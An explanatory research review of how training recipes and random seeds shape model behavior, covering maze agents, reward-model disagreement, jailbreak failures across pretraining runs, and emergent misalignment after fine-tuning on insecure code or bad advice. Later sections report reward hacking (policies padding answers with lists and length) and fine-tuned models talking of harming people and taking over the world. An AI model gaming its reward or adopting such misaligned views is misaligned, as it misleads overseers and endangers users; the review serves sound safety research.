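| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
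| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

All the regularities appear here. The cross outweighs red after training on a red cross, but red outweighs the diamond after training on a red diamond. In the third row, the agent already values red when the second stage begins, so the shortfall is 0.83 instead of 1.43. The cross ends with just over a third of the value it gets when trained alone, while the diamond keeps nearly all of its value. Reversing the order more than doubles the value of the cross.

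The values then give a forecast for any pair. If the agent in the first row is offered a blue cross and a red ring, it should reach the blue cross first 50 percent of the time, the red ring first 29 percent, and neither 21 percent.

So far S, τ and the starting value of the latents have been given. There are 57 of these numbers, 55 of them in S, which has zeros below its diagonal. Brown and Young find them by comparing the forecasts with the real agents. For each agent and pair, they compute the KL divergence

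Σ p ln(p/q)

where p is the observed share of each of the three outcomes and q the forecast share. It is zero for a perfect forecast. They then adjust the 57 numbers to lower the average over all agents and pairs. The method therefore needs data from many trained agents before it can forecast a new recipe.

### How accurate the forecasts are

Brown and Young compared their method with versions that leave something out. The table gives the average KL divergence, where lower is better. The last two columns show results for kinds of training that were absent from the fitting data.

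| Forecast | All agents | Held-out quarter of training sequences | Fitted on one-stage training, tested on two-stage | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.151 | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Ignores the order of the goals | 0.153 | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Allows no confusion between features | 0.177 | 0.179 | 0.207 | 0.176 |
| Uses only the last goal | 0.204 | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
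| Gives each outcome one third | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The most impressive result is the 0.185, which came from a model fitted only to agents with one goal. It predicted the two-stage agents, whose goal changed during training, about twice as well as uniform guessing did. The model predicts that early goals persist only because it starts the second stage where the first one ended.

Knowing which goals an agent trained on contributes much more to the overall accuracy than knowing their order, even though reversing two goals can change the agent's preferences a lot. Brown and Young acknowledge that order accounts for a small part of the variation and that their model may not fully capture its effect.

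As a benchmark, they also fitted values directly to each agent's observed choices. The average divergence is 0.125 with separate values for each agent's ten features and 0.092 with separate values for its 24 objects. Forecasting from the recipe therefore loses surprisingly little accuracy compared with measuring the agent, as long as objects are treated as sums of features. Part of the remaining gap comes from that assumption.

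The method also picked the right object in 87.7 percent of the pairs that were not near-ties, or 79.0 percent when Brown and Young left out episodes in which the agent reached neither object. Leaving those episodes out doesn't change which object the agent preferred, so the difference must come from which pairs count as near-ties. An agent that reaches one object in 4 percent of episodes and the other in 2 percent is close to a tie when all episodes are counted, but has a clear two-to-one preference when only the episodes in which it reached an object are counted. The 79.0 percent is more comparable to the 89.7 percent from the coherence test, which also compares only the two objects.

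### One agent per recipe

Brown and Young list among their limitations that they trained each agent with a single seed. Their description of the setup gives 190 unique training pipelines and 298 agents, but the 190 almost certainly leave out the 108 agents trained without distractors, which would explain the whole difference without any repeated runs. Their appendices report no repeated runs either, so their results don't show how much two agents with the same training history would differ.

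The method's accuracy still limits how large the effect of the seed can be. Each agent had its own random seed, which the method didn't use, so any effect of the seed counts as prediction error. Across the 7,152 combinations of agent and object, the predictions explain 68 percent of the variance in the scores from the agents' own choices. By the variance formula in the first section, differences between runs of one recipe can account for at most about 32 percent, so seeds evidently don't outweigh the recipe in these mazes.

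That ceiling is high, however. If the seed alone decides which object an agent prefers for a share q of the pairs, with half the runs going each way, and the method gets every other pair right, its accuracy is 1 − q/2, which equals 79 percent when q is 42 percent. If the method does only as well on the other pairs as the agents' own scores do, q falls to about 27 percent. An accuracy of 79 percent is also compatible with the seed having no effect and all the errors coming from the model.

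The ceiling may also be somewhat too low, because the agents are not independent. The 96 two-stage agents without distractors were trained from 12 one-stage agents. If the agent trained on a red cross happened to acquire an odd preference, the eight agents trained from it probably inherited some of it, and the method would attribute the oddity to the red cross. The estimate of the cross's salience rests on three agents in the one-stage data, one for each color. Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) observed a similar inheritance in image classifiers in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*. When they trained a second network on top of a finished one, its preference for shape over color closely matched that of the network below it.

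Ramanauskas and Şimşek found an agent that shows how this could mislead. Agent-1983 trained only on red lines, yet it capably pursued a blue line when it had to choose between blue and green. They could tell this was unusual because they had 99 other agents from the same recipe. If Agent-1983 had been their only agent, its behavior would have looked like evidence that training on red makes agents value blue. Most of the confusion between features that Brown and Young measured is probably not peculiar to individual agents, because including it improved the forecasts for held-out recipes.

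Brown and Young argue that their many recipes contain symmetries that act somewhat like repeated seeds, which is partly right. If the rest of the maze is neutral in color, an agent trained on a red cross and one trained on a blue cross are two runs of the same recipe with the colors swapped. Their choices should match after swapping red and blue in the test objects, and any remaining mismatch beyond the noise of 100 episodes would be due to the seed. By this reasoning, the agents without distractors include 20 such pairs, four with one goal and 16 whose second goal was black. Brown and Young report only averages over many agents, which do not show how well each pair matches, but they have released their data, so someone could make this comparison without training any agents.

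Twenty pairs would be enough to estimate the average spread roughly, but too few to learn much about rare outliers. Training ten agents on each of the 12 single goals would take 120 runs, far fewer than the 298 already done, and would show which goals lead to consistent preferences.

The method would also need a change to forecast the spread across seeds. It starts every agent from the same latent values and returns one forecast per recipe, so it forecasts typical behavior. The obvious change would be to vary the starting values at random, and a feature with an early lead would then keep it through training. Estimating the size of that variation would require repeated runs of the same recipe.

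### Why regular and arbitrary choices can coexist

Brown and Young find that preferences vary systematically with the recipe, and their study mostly measures how the average m(R) changes between recipes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek find that an arbitrary choice of color channel varies from seed to seed, which is a measure of the variance v(R) within a few recipes. A recipe can have a predictable average on most pairs of objects while its results on a few pairs still depend on the seed. Whether the recipe or the seed matters more seems to depend on the objects and on what else is in the maze.

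The red and blue goals of Brown and Young each occupy a single color channel, which removes the tie that the yellow line created, but other ties may remain. A black goal would be invisible on a black floor, so the floor must be lighter. If it is white, a red goal appears as a dark patch in both the green and blue channels, and an agent could use either one to find it. An agent relying on the green channel would then go to blue objects and overlook green ones, while an agent relying on the blue channel would do the opposite. The red-line agents in the last section also disagreed with one another, even though their goal occupied a single channel.

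The recipe seems to have more influence on whether an agent prefers color or shape. In the original yellow-line experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the agent usually followed color, whereas most of Brown and Young's agents favored shape. Resolution is one likely reason. In the largest of the original mazes, a cell was only two or three pixels across, too few to show a shape reliably, while Brown and Young draw every object at 16 by 16 pixels. Backgrounds also matter. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) reports that image models relied more on shape when the background texture was less prominent. A forecaster can know both the resolution and the background before training starts.

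Even where the training recipe fixes the direction of a preference, the seed can affect its strength. Ritter and colleagues trained 15 copies of an image classifier with different seeds and showed each copy a picture of an object, one picture that matched its shape, and another that matched its color. All 15 copies favored shape, choosing the shape match 62.8 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points. Their ordinary accuracy was almost identical and did not predict the strength of the preference. The test had only 50 sets of pictures, so the standard deviation amounts to two or three answers, and some of it may be due to the test's small size.

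Which feature an agent learns may be more arbitrary when the features have similar salience. In the fitted model, the cross has about twice the salience of red, so nearly every run trained on a red cross should learn mainly the cross. Red and the diamond are much closer, at 4.5 and 3.5, so a small difference in the initial weights could decide which one a run relies on. If so, repeated runs on a red diamond should vary more than repeated runs on a red cross, though nobody has tested this.

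Distractors can remove the ambiguity. If the goal is a red diamond and the maze also contains a red ring, an agent that heads for anything red will waste steps on the ring, so training favors the diamond shape. In the simulation, a distractor adds a term to the gradient that lowers the value of the distractor's features. A blue ring would do much less, because an agent can tell it from the red diamond by either color or shape. Like the levels with randomly placed coins, a distractor removes ambiguity only between the cues it separates.

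Brown and Young tested one small network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two goals in sequence. In the longer term, they aim to forecast how several stages of training shape large language models, whose goals may not divide into a color and a shape.

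## Language models whose pretraining was repeated

Brown and Young's two-stage maze agents could inherit odd preferences from their first-stage agents. Language models are also trained in stages, and a developer usually pretrains one model and builds many fine-tuned versions on it. McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERTs shared one set of pretrained weights, as did Ginjala and colleagues' six speech models, so those experiments could measure only the effect of chance in fine-tuning. To measure the effect of chance in pretraining, researchers have to repeat the pretraining with new seeds and give every resulting model the same later training.

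Repeating the pretraining of a large language model takes a lot of compute. For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), researchers pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models, changing only the seed for the initial weights. Each run took about 15,000 GPU hours, according to Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. Most of the evidence therefore comes from much smaller models.

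### Steady averages and unsteady answers

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, released 25 BERT models, each pretrained from its own initial weights and with its own data order. D'Amour and colleagues had already found that separately pretrained BERTs differed substantially on several stress tests, including HANS. To study gender bias, Sellam and colleagues trained a small network on top of each frozen BERT to decide whom a pronoun refers to, repeating this step with five seeds. They then tested the networks on sentences about people in 60 occupations.

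Accuracy varied little across pretraining seeds, at 62.6 percent with a spread of 1.2 points, but bias varied a great deal. Sellam and colleagues measured bias as the correlation between a model's tendency to link each occupation with one gender and the occupation's actual gender balance. This correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. Part of the range may reflect the small test, since a correlation of about 0.4 over 60 occupations has a standard error of about 0.11.

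A change to the recipe still had a predictable effect on average. Sellam and colleagues continued pretraining each BERT on text with randomly swapped gendered pronouns. The correlation fell for most seeds, and its average fell from 0.42 to 0.26. But an untreated BERT at the low end of the range was less biased than the average treated one, so someone who compared one BERT of each kind could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

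Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, repeated pretraining for models that generate text. They assembled ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with seeds that changed both the initial weights and the makeup of the training batches. Average accuracy was largely stable across seeds. To compare individual answers, they used Cohen's kappa,

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

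where a is the share of questions on which two models agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. On two sets of science questions, κ settled near 0.5. If four answers are equally popular, chance agreement is 25 percent, so two such runs give the same answer to only about five questions in eight.

Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters failed, with sudden jumps in the loss and poor final accuracy. None of the 40 runs of smaller models did. Two failures in ten runs are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate as high as 51 percent at that size, so these runs are weak evidence of how often such a recipe fails.

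Van der Wal and colleagues then asked whether bad runs could be detected early from their weights. They computed summary statistics of the weights at each saved checkpoint, such as their overall magnitude, and used a statistical model to sort the checkpoints into five states. Normal runs moved through the states in order, while the two bad runs fell back to earlier ones. The bad runs began to deviate long before their scores dropped. The number of checkpoints each run spent in each state explained 99 percent of the variance in final scores for models of this size.

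But the prediction was reliable only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, so a developer who used it to stop bad runs would save at most a sixth of the computation. It also mainly separates failed runs from normal ones. At the smaller sizes, the same method explained 3 to 75 percent of the variance. With ten scores and four counts that can vary freely, a regression explains about 44 percent of the variance in pure noise on average, so these figures are weak evidence that the weights predict differences among normal runs.

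### Reward models from different pretraining runs

The pretraining seed can also affect a language model indirectly, through the reward used to train it. People can't grade every answer a model gives during reinforcement learning, so developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer. This model scores each answer, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted preference by the same formula that Brown and Young used for their agents' choices between objects.

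Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five copies of a language model at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each copy with five seeds, producing 25 reward models per task and size. The standard deviation of the 25 models' accuracies on held-out data was 0.3 to 1.2 points, depending on the task and size.

Their simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n, in which a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. The table shows how often two of the largest reward models picked the same summary of a forum post.

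| Summaries to choose from | Agreement by chance | Different pretraining seeds | Same pretraining seed, new fine-tuning seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 78% | 86% |
| 4 | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| 16 | 6% | 40% | 57% |
| 64 | 2% | 26% | 43% |

Agreement across pretraining seeds did not increase with reward model size. With 64 summaries, it was 30 percent for models with 220 million parameters and 26 percent for those with 3 billion.

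Disagreement about which of 64 summaries is best matters little if several are equally good, so the scores are more informative. Choosing the best of 64 raised the average score from 0.67 to 2.88 according to the reward model that chose them. Reward models with the same pretraining but a different fine-tuning seed gave the same summaries an average of 2.63, and models from other pretraining runs gave them 2.35. About 11 percent of the apparent gain therefore disappears with a new fine-tuning seed and 24 percent with a new pretraining seed. Some of the remaining gain may not be real either, because all 25 models learned from the same human judgments.

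As reinforcement learning moves the policy away from the kind of text the reward models were trained on, they increasingly disagree about how to rank its answers, especially when they come from different pretraining runs. In *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment*, the workshop paper that preceded this study, Eisenstein, Berant and colleagues conclude that the reward model's pretraining seed heavily influences the resulting policy. A developer could therefore keep the language model, the preference data and every setting the same, and still get a noticeably different policy by using a reward model from another pretraining run.

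### Why averaging reward models helps only in part

An obvious remedy is to average several reward models, so that one model's mistake counts for less. Suppose each model's error on an answer has variance σ², and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The error of an average of n models then has variance

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n

Adding models shrinks only the second term, so the variance never falls below ρσ². Five models reduce it to 0.68σ² if ρ is 0.6 and to 0.44σ² if ρ is 0.3.

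Eisenstein and colleagues used reward models to choose among 64 summaries. With their largest reward models, the summaries a single model chose beat the original policy's 85.3 percent of the time. Averaging five models that differed in their fine-tuning seed raised this to 87.3 percent, and averaging five that differed in their pretraining seed raised it to 90.0 percent. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may share some errors of the models it judged.

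Averaging reward models across pretraining seeds did not stop reward hacking in reinforcement learning. The training includes a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point, and weakening it lets the policy optimize harder for the reward. Eisenstein and colleagues weakened this penalty tenfold in summarization, using their smallest reward models. The judge's score for the policy fell from −0.40 to −1.78 with a single reward model, but only from −0.37 to −0.82 with an average over five pretraining seeds.

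The reward models shared some errors. On a task where an assistant answers users' questions, about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data were lists. After reinforcement learning with three of the five individual reward models, or with the average of all five, about half the answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length when models were trained on the averaged reward, and models trained for factual accuracy wrote short summaries that left out numbers.

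Like the surgical ink in the skin photographs, these shared faults come from the recipe, so a new seed does not remove them. Optimizing the policy for high reward makes the problem worse. When only one model overrates an answer, the others lower the average, so the policy ends up favoring answers that most of the models overrate. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried subtracting a penalty for disagreement, but that can't help with an error on which all the models agree.

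### Which prompts a model fails to refuse

None of these experiments includes a model trained to refuse harmful requests. In an October 2026 study that does, Chang and colleagues examined whether models from two pretraining runs on the same data, given the same safety training, fail on the same prompts.

Chang and colleagues started from an existing collection of 75 language models with 1 billion parameters each, pretrained on 25 data recipes with three seeds per recipe. A data recipe is one way of selecting, filtering and mixing the text, so it is only part of what this report calls a recipe. They gave all the models the same post-training, first on example answers that included refusals and then on pairs of better and worse answers. They did this with two seeds, which produced 150 models. They gave each model 3,212 adversarial prompts (jailbreaks) from public benchmarks, sampled 20 responses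 to each, and used an automated judge to measure how often the model failed to refuse.

Each model has a list of 3,212 failure rates, and Chang and colleagues correlated the lists of every pair of models. Twenty samples give only a rough estimate of a failure rate, so even identical models would not correlate perfectly. To correct for this, Chang and colleagues divided each correlation by √(ρ_a ρ_b), where ρ_a and ρ_b measure how closely each model's failure rates match when they are estimated again from fresh samples.

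Two models built on the same pretraining run had an average correlation of 0.984. The average fell to 0.811 when the pretraining seed differed, and was only slightly lower, at 0.779, when the pretraining data differed too. The order was the same for all 25 data recipes.

Most of the 0.811 correlation reflects prompts that are easy or hard for every model. If each list is a sum of independent parts, the correlations imply that the part common to all models accounts for 0.779 of the variance, the data recipe for 0.032, the pretraining run for 0.173 and the post-training seed for 0.016. The first column of the table leaves out the common part and gives the other three as shares of what remains. The second column gives Chang and colleagues' own breakdown of the variance in each model's overall failure rate.

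| Source of the difference between models | Which prompts a model fails on | How often it fails overall |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 14% | 49% |
| Pretraining run | 78% | 32% |
| Post-training seed | 7% | 19% |

The data recipe therefore affects how often a model fails much more than which prompts it fails on. The two columns can differ because correlation doesn't depend on the overall failure rate. If one model failed 5 points more often than another on every prompt, their per-prompt failure rates would still correlate perfectly.

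Even the forecast of the overall rate is imprecise. The 95 percent interval for the recipe's 49 percent share runs from 12 to 70 percent. The average failure rates of the data recipes have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, and a single model typically lies 3.44 points from its recipe's average. When Chang and colleagues compared two data recipes using one model of each, the recipes ranked in the opposite order from their six-model averages 23.4 percent of the time. Using three pretraining runs per recipe lowered the typical error to 1.99 points.

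Safety test results for one model also carry over poorly to a model from another pretraining run. When one model failed on a prompt at least 90 percent of the time, a second model from the same pretraining run failed that often on the same prompt in 75 percent of cases. The figure was 61 percent for a model from a new pretraining run on the same data and 59 percent for a model trained on different data. In one benchmark with 91 groups of prompts, both models had their highest failure rate on the same group in 67 percent of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27 percent of pairs that shared just the data.

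A model's failures are distinctive enough to identify the pretraining run it came from. Chang and colleagues took one model from each of the 75 runs as a reference and matched its sibling to the reference with the most similar list of failures. They matched all 75 correctly, and averaged 98 percent with only 50 randomly chosen prompts. When they matched models from unseen runs to their data recipe, they were right in 24 of 50 cases, against a chance rate of one in 25. The failures therefore also reflect the data recipe, but much less strongly than the run.

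This is partly good news for a developer who builds several versions on one pretrained model, because test results for one version should be a good guide to how another version with the same post-training behaves. But Chang and colleagues changed only the order of the post-training examples, so their result may not hold for a version fine-tuned on different data.

It's also unclear why the post-training seed mattered so little here when the fine-tuning seed mattered so much for the BERTs and the speech models. Chang and colleagues' models don't have the random final layer that the BERTs had, but neither did the speech models. The difference may be partly because the safety training here directly covers the tested behavior, whereas the speech models were tested on recordings unlike those they trained on.

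The automated judge is a weak point because it often missed refusals. It put the average failure rate at 52.8 percent, which Chang and colleagues revised to 27.8 percent after auditing its labels. A judge that makes the same mistake on similar responses would make related models look more alike than they are, so two of the researchers labeled 1,200 responses from four models by hand. The correlation between models that shared a pretraining run exceeded the correlation between models from different runs by 0.156 with the human labels and by 0.203 with the judge's. The judge's labels may therefore exaggerate the effect. The interval for the difference with human labels is wide, from 0.036 to 0.294, but it excludes zero.

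### The same seed on the same hardware

The seed in these pretraining runs sets both the initial weights and the order of the data. Chang and colleagues tested whether a developer can recover a particular model by reusing its seed. They repeated one of the runs twice with its original seed, and so with the same initial weights and data order, then gave both models the usual post-training. The reruns differed from the original in hardware and software, and from each other only in tiny irregularities of GPU arithmetic.

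| The two models come from | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run | 0.985 |
| The two reruns, with the same seed and hardware | 0.851 |
| A rerun and the original, with the same seed | 0.839 and 0.842 |
| Runs with different seeds, same data | 0.814 |

All these figures are for one data recipe. Averaged over the three same-seed comparisons, reusing the seed recovered only about 18 percent of the similarity that comes from sharing a run. That advantage is uncertain because it rests on repeats of a single run. On harmless prompts the advantage reversed, with an average correlation of 0.819 for the same seed and 0.851 for different seeds. Chang and colleagues also ran partial repeats that shared only the initial weights or only the data order, and neither detectably raised the correlation.

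In a shorter experiment with three runs from one seed, the weights differed by a few parts in a million after the first step and by about 2 percent by step 100. At the end of full training, the weights of the two reruns were 93.5 percent as far apart as those of runs with different seeds. Earlier work had found the same sensitivity in image classifiers, as the first section described, but in these language models it changes which harmful requests the model refuses.

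A developer who kept the seed but lost the weights could not expect to recreate the tested model by retraining. Fixing the order of the arithmetic might make the run repeatable, but Chang and colleagues did not try that. Without a fixed order, the run is a more useful unit of analysis than the seed, because most of the variation between runs remains unexplained even when the recipe and seed are known.

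### Whether larger models grow alike

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) gives the strongest reason to expect less variation in larger models. The study used five of the ten PolyPythias seeds at each model size. It measured the KL divergence between two models' probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word), averaged over 4,662 positions in held-out text.

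The models went through four phases. For about the first 16 steps, they all gave every token nearly equal probability, so they differed little. Between steps 16 and 256, they became much more alike as they learned how common each word is. They then moved apart until about step 2,000 while learning to use the preceding words. After that, they slowly became more alike again. Larger models did so faster, and the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had begun. Every model kept getting better at predicting text throughout training, so a falling loss does not show that runs are converging.

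One would expect this if all the models approach the same target. A model that predicted text perfectly would give the true probabilities, so every seed would lead to the same predictions. Larger models get closer to that limit. Fehlauer and colleagues saw a similar pattern on a test of grammar and in the later training of the MultiBERTs.

This convergence is in the average prediction on ordinary text, though, and common words dominate that average. Fehlauer and colleagues found that on rare tokens, the models were further apart after training than before it. The models also stayed further apart on nouns, verbs and adjectives than on words such as "the" and "of".

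The average divergence between models can fall even as they move apart in rare contexts. For example, if the divergence falls from 0.10 to 0.05 in 99 percent of contexts and rises from 0.5 to 1.0 in the other 1 percent, the average falls from 0.104 to 0.060. Adversarial prompts are rare contexts of this kind. Whether a model refuses one may depend on the first few words of its response, where a modest difference in probabilities can change the whole answer.

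The larger PolyPythias models' agreement on the science questions stayed near κ = 0.5 until the end of training, even as their next-token predictions grew more alike. These models never had safety training, so neither measure tests refusals directly.

Studies that did measure fine-tuned behavior give mixed evidence on the effect of model size. Eisenstein and colleagues found no increase in agreement between reward models from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Chang and colleagues repeated their comparison at smaller sizes for one data recipe. Changing the pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. The smaller drop at 1 billion might be the start of a decline, but three runs per size are too few to establish one, and the smaller models came from checkpoints slightly before the end of the planned training.

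Current models have far more than 1 billion parameters and usually go through reinforcement learning, which Chang and colleagues left out. They also used a single published post-training procedure throughout. Reinforcement learning could reduce the differences between pretraining runs if the reward clearly favors one behavior. If several behaviors earn the same reward, training may instead amplify whichever one the pretrained model already favored, as in the earlier three-action example, and the differences could grow.

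Post-training the ten 7-billion-parameter models from *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* would extend the refusal test to models seven times larger without new pretraining. As of 2025, the ten models were not publicly available, according to van der Wal and colleagues.

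## Emergent misalignment across repeated fine-tuning runs

Chang and colleagues tested models on harmful requests, which their safety training was meant to handle. Fine-tuning can also change behavior on inputs very different from the training data. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on narrow, flawed data, such as bad medical advice, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. It matters for safety whether this depends on the training recipe or on the seed.

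Betley, Tan and colleagues first reported the effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then talked about harming people and taking over the world when asked questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, so the flaws alone did not cause it.

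### Twelve models, two seeds each

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested for it in 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and, separately, on secure code, then repeated both runs with a second seed. Each fine-tuned model completed 240 unfinished sentences, such as "When my existence is threatened, I would", three times. Another language model scored the completions from 0 (misaligned) to 10 (fully aligned).

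Schreiber and Goldstein measure the effect as the secure-code model's average score minus the insecure-code model's, because any fine-tuning can make a model somewhat less safe. They call the effect consistent if this gap is statistically significant with both seeds. Only two of the 12 models met that standard.

| Model | Billions of parameters | Gap, first seed | Gap, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
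| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06 (p < 0.001) | 4.42 (p < 0.001) |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02 (p < 0.001) | 1.21 (p < 0.001) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 (p = 0.051) | 2.06 (p < 0.001) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 (p = 0.205) | 2.29 (p = 0.010) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 (p = 0.192) | 1.00 (p < 0.001) |
| Six other models | 4 to 120 | −1.46 to 0.33 | −0.48 to 0.35 |

The twelfth model, Llama-3.1-8B, had a gap of 0.07 with the first seed and no result for the second.

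Three models showed a significant effect with only one of their two seeds, but none gives clear evidence that its two runs behaved differently. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the p-values imply standard errors of about 1.06 and 0.89 for the two gaps, so the difference of 0.95 between them has a standard error of about 1.4. For the other two models, the gaps differ by 1.5 and 1.8 standard errors, assuming each model's two gaps are equally precise.

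The starting model matters more than the seed here. By the variance formula from the first section, the starting model explains about 91 percent of the variance in the 22 gaps from the 11 models with two runs. Correcting for having only two runs per model lowers this to about 84 percent, or 72 percent without DeepSeek-V3.1. The standard deviation between runs of one model is about 0.53 points, part of which is sampling error. With that much variation, a researcher would need about six runs per recipe to reliably detect a one-point difference between the gaps of two recipes.

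Larger models tended to have larger gaps. The correlation between gap size and parameter count was 0.67 across the 12 open models and GPT-4o, whose size is an outside estimate. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that the correlation could be due to DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o, or might reflect differences between model families.

The two-in-12 figure applies only to insecure code. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became significantly misaligned, and the correlation with size rose to 0.90. The test sentences include questions about harm and safety, which are much closer to medical advice than to code. So a forecaster who knew only that a developer had used flawed data would miss most of what determines the outcome.

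### When the misalignment appears

Schreiber and Goldstein also tested checkpoints saved during the roughly 40 steps of training. For each of the seven runs that ended with a significant gap on insecure code, they found the last checkpoint where the gap was not yet significant. At that checkpoint, the models had on average learned 93 percent of what they would learn about writing insecure code. In five of the seven runs, a developer could have stopped before the gap became significant and kept at least 90 percent of the skill.

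"Late" here means late in learning the task. DeepSeek-V3.1 learned so quickly that its last safe checkpoint was step 8 with both seeds. The timing can also vary between runs. For Qwen3-235B, the last safe checkpoint was step 24 with one seed, when the model had learned 97 percent of the task, and step 12 with the other, when it had learned 75 percent. A stopping point chosen from one run might therefore be too late for the next. When models were fine-tuned on medical advice, misalignment appeared much earlier, and stopping before it always meant giving up more than a tenth of the progress in training loss.

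A checkpoint counts as safe if its gap isn't statistically significant, so a small gap could go unnoticed. Early stopping may also hide misalignment instead of preventing it. Schreiber and Goldstein gave the early-stopped Qwen3-235B instructions designed to bring out bad behavior, such as telling it to be malicious. Between 43 and 48 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with 52 to 53 percent for the fully trained model and 21 to 27 percent for the one trained on secure code. Early stopping worked better for DeepSeek-V3.1. When told to be evil, the early-stopped model gave misaligned answers 45 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for the fully trained model and 36 percent for the secure-code one.

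### Searching for a well-behaved run with the same loss

If the outcome were underspecified, some runs should fit the fine-tuning data equally well and still behave well elsewhere. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for such runs by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. Some schedules lowered the learning rate smoothly, and others raised it again at intervals, which might move the model from one minimum of the loss to another.

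They then looked for pairs of runs in which one had a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other, and recorded the largest difference in score. On 24 questions, the largest difference was 16 to 17 points out of 100, which seems to indicate a real alternative. On 320 questions it was only 1.5 to 2.1 points, and on another set of 200 it was about 4. Picking the largest difference among many pairs favors chance results, especially when the question set is small.

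The training loss predicted the alignment score much better. On the 320 questions, the correlation between the two was 0.84, so the loss explains about 71 percent of the variance between runs. Runs that fitted the bad advice more closely were more misaligned. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the runs either all reached the same minimum or reached different minima that were equally misaligned.

This suggests that the data, the starting model and the amount of training determine the average result, at least for this recipe. But the search covered one model and one dataset, and it varied the learning schedule, not the seed. It also compared averages over questions. Chang and colleagues' models failed at similar rates but differed in which prompts they failed on, and averages would hide a difference like that here.

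Well-behaved solutions may also exist that ordinary training doesn't find. Zhang and colleagues cite Soligo and colleagues, who found that a model can learn to give bad advice only in the trained domain, but that training reaches the broadly misaligned solution much more easily. If so, retraining with a new seed would reveal little, as with Teney and colleagues' picture collages, but penalizing broad changes during training might lead to a different solution.

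How a fine-tuned model will answer different questions can be partly predicted before fine-tuning starts. Zhang and colleagues used the starting model's internal activations on each question to predict how well the fine-tuned model would answer it, and explained 20 to 50 percent of the variance. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used a simpler predictor, the distance between a prompt's activations and the average for the fine-tuning data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between this distance and the harmfulness of the answers was −0.73, so prompts closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers. Predictions for single prompts would be less accurate, because the correlation was calculated from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and from the best-performing layer of each network.

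### The same content in another format

If the training data determine the outcome, their content or their format could be responsible. Li and colleagues rewrote datasets in a different format while keeping their content. In one example, a question about whether a new exercise routine affects blood donation became a request to complete a function that checks a donor's eligibility, with the same bad advice inside the code. They also converted a dataset of unpopular aesthetic preferences into code, and turned insecure code into answers to people seeking programming advice.

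In every model and dataset tested, the code format produced less misalignment than the advice format, by 52.5 percent on average. Describing the data only by subject would not distinguish the two versions. The effect of format may also explain part of the contrast between insecure code and medical advice in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, where both the subject and the format changed.

Answer length can matter too. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model became misaligned in the first stage and seemed to recover after 40 safe examples. It then stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice, as if the safe examples had protected it.

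Rao and colleagues noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the immunity disappeared, and the second round of risky advice misaligned the model again. They interpret this as evidence that emergent misalignment is less robust than earlier work implied. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the first round of risky advice did misalign the model. Nadaf (2026) makes this objection in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, noting that the mismatch was in the safe answers Rao and colleagues generated, not in the original datasets.

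### Whether different runs share a misalignment direction

Fine-tuned models might also resemble one another internally. At each layer, a language model represents text as a long list of numbers, its activations. Researchers can subtract the average activations for aligned answers from the average for misaligned ones and treat the result as a direction. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues reported that this direction was nearly the same in models fine-tuned on different datasets, with a cosine similarity mostly above 0.8, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

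If that held generally, a developer could find the direction once and use it to detect or suppress misalignment in any later run. Nadaf provides some support. Separate fine-tuning on medical, financial and extreme-sports advice shifted the activations of three Qwen models in nearly the same way, with a similarity index of 0.90. The index was 0.11 for comparable models with random changes.

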